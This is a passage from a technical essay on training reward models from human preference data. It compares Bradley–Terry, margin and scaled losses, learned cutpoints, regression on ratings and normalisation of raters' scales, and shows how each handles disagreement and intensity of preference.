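scaled loss = −m ln σ(Δ), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

Scaling the loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data. The scaled loss is lower than the margin loss when the model already ranks the pair correctly, and higher when the prediction is badly wrong. For a "much better" pair with Δ = 1, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. With Δ = −3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00.

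Other developers change the target or discard data. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) converts each label into a target probability Z and minimises −Z ln σ(m) − (1 − Z) ln σ(−m), where m is now the fitted margin for A. Z might be 1 for "A better", 0.75 for "A slightly better", 0.25 for "B slightly better" and 0 for "B better". The paper also reports that the developers of Llama 3 collected labels at four strengths, merged the top two and discarded pairs with the other two.

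The next table shows the margin for A over B that each method would reach on the three populations with unlimited labels. The calculations use m = 1 for "slightly", m = 2 for "much", and a rater cutpoint of 2. The last row gives the results for the ordered-response model fitted with a single gap for everyone.

| Method | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average utility gap | 0.85 | 2.03 | −0.44 |
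| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Margin loss | 1.74 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| Scaled loss | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Target probabilities | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| "Much" labels only | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Ordered response, one gap | 0.85 | 2.17 | 1.09 |

Unlike plain Bradley–Terry, all of these methods give different results for the different populations, but the order of the populations depends on the method. The margin loss puts Population 1 lowest, and the scaled loss puts it highest. None of the methods ranks B above A in Population 3. Reweighting can't fix that here, because A wins 64 to 36 even among the "much" labels.

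Each method also reduces the raters' answers to one number, so the fitted score doesn't show their disagreement. If half the raters said "A much better" and the other half said "B much better", every method would give a margin of zero, just as it would if both halves had said "slightly better". The margin and scaled losses do use every conflicting label in the data, but these labels push the same two scores in opposite directions, and the reward model keeps only the net effect.

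The measured benefits of the margin term are small. Touvron and colleagues compared three versions of the helpfulness reward model:

| Stated strength | No margin term | Small margin term | Large margin term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 percent | 80.4 percent | 80.7 percent |
| Better | 66.9 percent | 67.3 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Slightly better | 59.8 percent | 60.4 percent | 60.5 percent |
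| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 percent | 55.0 percent | 54.3 percent |
| All pairs | 62.5 percent | 63.0 percent | 62.9 percent |

The gain is largest for clear preferences, and the large margin term slightly hurts accuracy on the closest pairs. The large margin term also split the reward scores into two clusters at the extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift. In the single-pair calculation, the margin loss also raises Population 1's margin from 0.85 to 1.74, although nobody's preference has changed.

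For the scaled loss, Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks a reward model to pick the better of two responses:

| Starting point | Plain Bradley–Terry | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model after training on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

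They credit the improvement to better use of the strength information, but part of it may be luck, since they tried several learning rates and reported whichever saved version of each model scored best on RewardBench itself. When they built the same three losses into direct preference optimisation, the resulting language models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of chat responses with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way.

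### Averaging labels before training

Wang and colleagues removed most of the disagreement from the HelpSteer2 data before training their models. Three to five annotators labelled each pair on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers kept the three labels that were closest together, dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. They then excluded pairs with an average of zero.

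When a pair has exactly three labels and the annotators disagree about the direction, the labels can stay within 2 points of each other only if each is +1 or −1. Their average is then +1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, so the procedure keeps the pair only if all three annotators chose the same response. With a preference rate of 70 percent for A, that happens in 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37 percent of panels, and A wins 93 percent of the pairs that are kept. These percentages are the same for Populations 1, 2 and 3.

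Suppose that, of five annotators, three from Population 2 say "A much better" and the other two say "B much better". The three closest labels are the identical ones for A, so the procedure discards the two labels for B and records a three-to-two split as a unanimous preference for A at maximum strength.

The filter dropped 10 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs because their labels were widely spread, and 22 percent of the remaining pairs had an average of zero. It raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of annotator agreement (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), from 0.49 for the raw labels to 0.88. The increase reflects the removal of disagreement from the data rather than closer agreement among annotators. Wang and colleagues justify the filter by its effect on RewardBench scores. Restoring the pairs with a wide spread lowered their best comparable model's score from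 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the labels instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. But every RewardBench item has one designated correct response, so representing a real difference of opinion does not improve a reward model's score.

HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) follows the same procedure. Wang and colleagues interpret a wide spread as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn which response is better by an agreed standard, but the excluded pairs are the most informative for measuring how a population feels about A and B.

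### Learning the cutpoints from data

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the margin and scaled losses are guesses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace them with an ordered-response model that learns its cutpoints together with the reward scores. Writing s for the difference between two responses' scores and ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … for the cutpoints, the probability that a label falls in category k is

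P(label k) = σ(ζ_k − s) − σ(ζ_(k−1) − s),

with the outermost cutpoints at minus and plus infinity. Training maximises the probability of the observed labels. In the symmetric version, the cutpoints for B mirror those for A, which must be so if exchanging the two responses simply reverses the label.

If the network puts every training pair in its correct category, multiplying all the scores and cutpoints by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss, so nothing stops them from growing. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large cutpoints to prevent this. A learned cutpoint of 2 then depends partly on the size of the penalty, so it can't be taken as a measurement of how raters use the word "much".

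They compared their method with the margin loss, the scaled loss and target probabilities, using three base models, two training datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks. The paper reports consistent gains, but the symmetric version of the method beat the best of the three alternatives in only seven of the twelve combinations. It had the highest average on RewardBench for Llama trained on HelpSteer2 (84.3 percent, against 80.2 for the margin loss), but scored below the scaled loss for Mistral on the same data (77.9 against 80.0). The scaled loss also beat the margin loss in seven of the twelve combinations, so these results don't settle which of those two older methods is better.

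The method had a clearer advantage in predicting the labels themselves. On 448 held-out pairs with seven possible labels, it predicted the exact label 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with the older losses and fitted cutpoints afterwards, the best figures were 16.1 and 48.7 percent.

In another test, they shifted training labels by one level to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. RewardBench scores barely changed, even when they shifted every label, which they attribute to the cutpoints absorbing the shift. This robustness is useful for ranking responses, but it also means that a high benchmark score is no evidence that the cutpoints are right. One would need to know that to distinguish Population 2 from a lukewarm population that exaggerates.

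A learned-cutpoint model of this kind still has one gap per pair. With the cutpoint fixed at 2, fitting it to Population 2 gives a gap of 2.17 and predicted shares of 54, 36, 9 and 2 percent for the four labels. The actual shares are 67, 3, 2 and 28 percent. Anyone who looks at the pair's individual labels can see the disagreement as a bad fit, but preserving it in the model requires a distribution of gaps instead of a single one. The mean-and-variance reward models of Zhang and colleagues partly do this, and the version trained with a KL-divergence loss was better than a simpler baseline at both predicting choices and identifying divisive pairs.

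Liu and colleagues would remove the ambiguity by defining the words numerically. Under their proposed guideline, "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the response. This turns the strength label into an estimate of how many people agree. A well-informed rater would give the same answer about Populations 1, 2 and 3, however strongly their members felt. Their theory also assumes that the average of Z equals the preference rate. If annotators' labels met that assumption, the target probabilities would average 0.70 in each population and the fitted margin would again be 0.847. There would be less sampling noise than with binary labels, but the labels would carry no information about intensity.

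## Adding ratings of each item

A developer can ask each rater to score A and B separately, for instance from 0 to 10, instead of offering a few strength labels. The difference between the scores estimates that rater's utility gap, including its sign. A generous rater adds the same amount to both scores, so generosity cancels out.

If raters reported their utilities exactly, the differences would give the population share, the average gap and the spread of the gaps. Real scores contain noise, and the next table assumes an unbounded scale and the same logistic noise in each difference as in a choice.

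| Population | Positive differences | Average difference | Standard deviation of the differences | Standard deviation of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 70 percent | 0.85 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 (split and strong) | 70 percent | 2.03 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 70 percent | −0.44 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The noise averages zero, so it doesn't bias the average difference. In Population 3, about 530 raters are enough for the average difference to fall two standard errors below zero, whereas no number of single choices would reveal its sign.

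The noise distorts the other two quantities. A noisy difference is positive exactly when the rater would have chosen A, so the share of positive differences is 70 percent in each population. In Population 1, the whole spread is noise. A developer can remove the noise by having raters score both responses twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the covariance between a rater's two differences equals the variance of the gaps. Populations 1 and 2 look different even without the second scoring, because 73 percent of the differences in Population 2 are larger than 4 in either direction, compared with 5 percent in Population 1.

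### Why least squares finds the average

A reward model can learn from scores by regression. It predicts a number û for each response, and training minimises the average squared difference between û and the raters' scores u. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the best prediction is the average utility, even if the training data don't record who gave which score. For one response, the quantity to minimise is

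E[(û − u)²] = û² − 2û E[u] + E[u²],

and its slope with respect to û is 2û − 2E[u], which is zero at û = E[u].

With unlimited data from Population 3, regression therefore puts A 0.44 below B, while Bradley–Terry puts A 0.85 above B. The results differ because under least squares, each rater pulls on the predicted gap in proportion to their distance from it, while under Bradley–Terry, no label's pull can exceed 1. At the least-squares prediction of −0.44, the majority's upward pull (0.80 × 2.39) and the minority's downward pull (0.20 × 9.56) are both 1.91. At the Bradley–Terry margin of 0.85, each label for B pulls down by 0.70, whether it came from a rater with a gap of −10 or a majority member who chose B by mistake.

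The proof assumes that the same mix of raters scores every response. If mostly lenient people score A and mostly strict people score B, regression will favour A even if nobody prefers it. Least squares puts no limit on one person's influence, so a few raters who score A and B very far apart can outweigh everyone else. Most importantly, the proof assumes that each reported number is the rater's utility, measured in the same unit for every rater.

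### When the minority only uses the ends of the scale

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give examples of how reviewers' scales can differ. One reviewer might give only scores between 0.6 and 1, and another only scores between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting two scores from the same reviewer removes that kind of difference. Subtraction doesn't help if one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, because the same pair of items then differs by 0.1 for the first reviewer and 0.8 for the second.

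In a population much like Population 3, raters score responses from 0 to 10. Eighty percent of them give A a 6 and B a 4, and the other 20 percent give A a 0 and B a 10. A's average score minus B's is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, which favours B.

The scores for A and B would be the same whether the minority really feels five times as strongly as the majority or feels no more strongly and simply gives a 10 to whatever it likes and a 0 to whatever it doesn't. In the second case, the minority's real gap would be about −2 on the majority's scale, and the average would be +1.2, in favour of A.

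Binary choices would hardly help. Changing the minority's gap in Population 3 from −10 to −1.946 would raise the preference rate only from 70 to 72.5 percent. Repeated questions would be more informative, because with the smaller gap the minority would pick A one time in eight instead of almost never. But repeated questions measure only the product βd, so careless raters with a large gap could also pick A one time in eight.

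A common remedy is to rescale each rater's scores so that everyone uses the same range. Suppose each rater also scores 18 other responses, and the majority's 20 scores run from 3 to 8 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The following table shows the gap between A and B after the developer divides it by each rater's own range or standard deviation.

| Treatment of the scores | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Average gap |
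|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | +2 | −10 | −0.40 |
| Divided by the rater's range | +0.40 | −1.00 | +0.12 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, if the minority gives every other response a 5 | +1.18 | −6.32 | −0.32 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, if the minority gives half of its responses a 0 and half a 10 | +1.18 | −2.00 | +0.54 |

Equalising the ranges flips the sign of the average whether the minority gives extreme scores only to A and B or to everything, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Equalising the standard deviations instead leaves a large gap between A and B for people who react strongly only to this pair, but shrinks the gap for people who react strongly to every pair. It would also shrink the gap for someone who really does care a great deal about everything.

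If A and B are the only responses rated, both methods remove all information about intensity. Each person's range is then the gap between their scores for A and B, so every gap becomes +1 or −1. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, which is the majority's share minus the minority's.

The steps of a rating scale may also differ in value for a single rater. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a rating of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean an answer is a fifth as good as one rated 5. If 80 percent of raters give A a 5 and B a 4, and the rest give A a 1 and B a 3, A's average rating is 0.4 higher than B's. But a 1 might mean "harmful", and avoiding harm might matter much more than improving a good answer. If the five ratings are worth 0, 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, A's average value minus B's is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 8 = −1.2, so B is better on average.

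Wang and Shah found that scores from different people contain some information even if nothing is known about their scales. In their setup, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, and each reviewer's scores rise with an item's true value in some unknown way. Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss. But choosing it with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the difference between the scores always beats a coin toss, though sometimes only slightly.

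For example, a strict reviewer might score the better item 0.4 and the worse one 0.1, while a lenient reviewer would score them 0.9 and 0.7. If the strict reviewer gets the better item and the lenient reviewer gets the worse one, the worse item scores higher by 0.3. If they swap items, the better item scores higher by 0.8. The difference that favors the better item is always the larger of the two, so it helps to trust large differences more. With one of Wang and Shah's formulas, the rule picks the better item 55 percent of the time in this example. Their result assumes that each item has one true value for everyone, so it doesn't settle how to weigh people who want different things.

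Wang and Shah also quote the machine-learning researcher John Langford, who reported that reviewer normalisation at a 2012 conference was generally "significantly harmful". They point out that differences in how reviewers use the scale are usually more complicated than a shift and a stretch, and that a few scores per reviewer may not be enough to estimate even those.

### Comparing utilities between people

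The difficulty would remain even if raters described their preferences perfectly. Economists typically use "utility" for a number that represents one person's preferences. If someone's choices between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions, we can compare the sizes of that person's own utility differences, but the unit is arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example that, from utility functions alone, it is meaningless to say that Alice's utility difference between coffee and tea is twice Bob's between beer and vodka. Bob's utilities would represent his preferences equally well if they were all multiplied by ten.

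People nevertheless make such comparisons all the time. Narens and Luce (1983) mention a spouse who gives something up because it means more to the other, and they note that we get better at these judgements as we get to know someone. A developer makes a similar judgement in deciding that the Pell Grant information matters more to a low-income student than a tidier answer matters to a rich one. That judgement relies on knowledge of the students' lives, which their scores don't contain.

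The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equalising the ranges is the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. Under this "zero-one rule", each person's best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0. According to a summary of his paper, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the rule applies only if a person's utilities have an upper and a lower limit. Without limits, every option is infinitely far from the top and the bottom for everyone, so people's positions within their ranges can't be compared.

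Hausman doesn't recommend using the rule to decide whose interests should prevail. In Weintraub's reconstruction of the argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman considers the rule unfair and concludes that well-being can't be the same as satisfying preferences. Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

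Equal ranges are practical because they give everyone the same maximum influence, so nobody gains by writing 1,000 where others write 10. But they also treat a person with little at stake like a person with a lot at stake. If the Pell Grant example has only two responses, equal ranges turn the high-income students' loss of 1 unit and the low-income students' gain of 20 into −1 and +1. The 80 percent majority then wins again, which unnormalised ratings could have prevented.

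*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for equal variance, as the method that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator of Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on such methods, concedes that their search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense. It also notes that if a normalisation always leads to an outcome that can't be improved for one person without hurting another, and doesn't simply follow one person's wishes, then irrelevant options can affect the result and people can gain by lying.

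Both problems arise in the example with scores from 0 to 10. If the developer adds another response and the majority gives it a 0, the majority's range grows from 5 points to 8. Their rescaled gap between A and B shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25, and the average gap falls from 0.12 to zero, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A majority rater who wants A to win can also raise their rescaled gap from 0.40 to 1 by scoring A at 8 and B at 3, the ends of their usual range.

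### Money as a common unit

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such answers, taking roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than they did for plain choices. One labeller's adjusted value was 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. The adjusted value for a pair of accurate answers about the nuclear family was 0.13.

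They then trained one model on the amounts and another on choices alone. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56 percent smaller. This suggests the amounts contain information the choices lack, although a model trained on choices has no particular reason to express its scores in the right units. They also observe that the amounts have thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That argument is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise on each pair, and a histogram of thousands of different pairs also depends on how much the pairs differ.

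Money is a familiar unit, but a dollar matters more to some people than to others. In the Pell Grant case, a wealthy student could offer more to avoid a dull paragraph than a poor student could offer to read it. The labellers also didn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying utilities by a constant changes nothing. This is true for one person's utilities, and they say they are trying to learn a single preference, the developer's. But if the labellers want different things, dividing each person's amounts by a different constant changes the average, and the dollar is no longer the common unit.

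### Ratings and comparisons from the same experts

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 15 experts scored Chinese paintings one at a time, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break. Each expert gave the 50 paintings assigned to their panel a whole number from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared the pairs on the same qualities. The experts gave 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons in total.

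The experts used the five-point scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. All of them could see reference paintings for the score levels while they worked. As with the experts' tie rates, differences between the paintings they rated may explain part of the range, but reference examples clearly don't guarantee a common scale.

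The experts agreed more with each other when they compared paintings:

| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Rank correlation between two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same verdict | 42.4 percent | 28.7 percent |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's two scores into a win, a loss or a tie. Kendall's W uses only the order of the paintings, so generous or extreme scoring doesn't lower it directly. But an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many paintings tied. Each expert also judged each painting about 24 times per quality in the comparisons, but scored it only once. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgements.

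The comparisons, however, took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took about 7. One expert's comparisons, which took about 7 hours, had a rank correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took about 1.4 hours altogether, had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from the whole panel's ratings. These correlations are measured against different rankings, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that ratings can be the better choice when expert time is limited.

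Zhao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of data. The comparisons mainly determined the order of the paintings, and a few paintings with similar scores from all five experts fixed the positions on the 1-to-5 scale. With these fixed points, two ranking methods gave final scores that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. The fixed points put the paintings on a common scale but not the experts, because high agreement about a painting is no evidence that the experts care about it equally.

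Collecting more scores doesn't make up for having few raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored the outputs of eight text-generation systems on 290 items, giving nearly 7,000 scores. The annotators' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The systems appeared to differ significantly when the test compared their differences with the leftover noise in individual scores (F = 18.62, where chance would produce values near 1). When the test compared them with how much the annotators disagreed about the systems, F was 0.59 and the difference was no longer significant. The second test is the right one if the three annotators stand in for a wider population.

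### Regression against Bradley–Terry in HelpSteer2-Preference

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also did both tasks, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Both measures were averaged over annotators, so the correlation for a single person is probably lower. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record small gaps like those in Population 1, but a direct comparison can show which item is preferred.

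Wang and colleagues also trained regression models on the same prompts and responses as their Bradley–Terry models. The next table compares the two kinds of model on RewardBench.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five rated qualities | 92.4 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by stated strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 93.7 |

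Extrapolating the change in the network's weights between the two stages further raised the last score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data's format matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. The combined method did best, presumably because the scores and the comparisons contain partly different information.

This experiment doesn't test whether regression is better at finding the average utility. The two methods should differ most on pairs that divide people, but Wang and colleagues had filtered many of these out of the comparisons, and the published helpfulness scores had been filtered similarly. RewardBench also doesn't score models on how well they represent disagreement.

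The regression model has one practical advantage, which is that its outputs usually stay within the range of the training scores, here 0 to 4, and keep the same meaning, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best combined model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and they are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

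Neither kind of model shows how opinions are distributed. Even a perfect regression model would predict only the average for each response. A developer has to look at the individual scores to tell whether a population is more like Population 1 or Population 2.

### A procedure for collecting and reporting ratings

1. Have the same raters score both responses and then choose between them. The choice gives a direction when the scores tie, and a rater who scores A higher but picks B has probably made a mistake or used different criteria. A break between the two tasks, like the two days in the painting study, makes raters less likely to copy their earlier answers.

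2. Give everyone a few shared anchor items to score, and leave A and B out of this set. The best anchors are responses that people probably care about to a similar degree, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to an everyday question. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, suppose the majority gives a good anchor an 8 and a bad one a 3. If the minority gives them a 10 and a 0, its extreme scores are probably a habit. Dividing each gap by the distance between that rater's anchor scores then gives an average of +0.12, in favour of A. If the minority also gives the anchors an 8 and a 3, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.08, and B stays ahead. The correction is only as good as the assumption that both groups care equally about the anchors.

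3. Keep a pseudonymous identifier for each rater. Without it, a developer can't subtract one person's scores from each other, use the anchors or measure noise from repeated scores. Standard errors should also depend on the number of raters, not the number of scores.

4. Report the distribution of the gaps before any average. A histogram, with the percentages of positive, zero and negative gaps, shows whether there is one cluster or two and how many people gave scores at the ends of the scale. Then give the average in raw points, after the anchor correction and with equal ranges. If all three have the same sign, the choice between these scales doesn't affect which response comes out ahead. If they differ, as −0.40 and +0.12 do in the example, the report should state which assumption about people's units decides the result.
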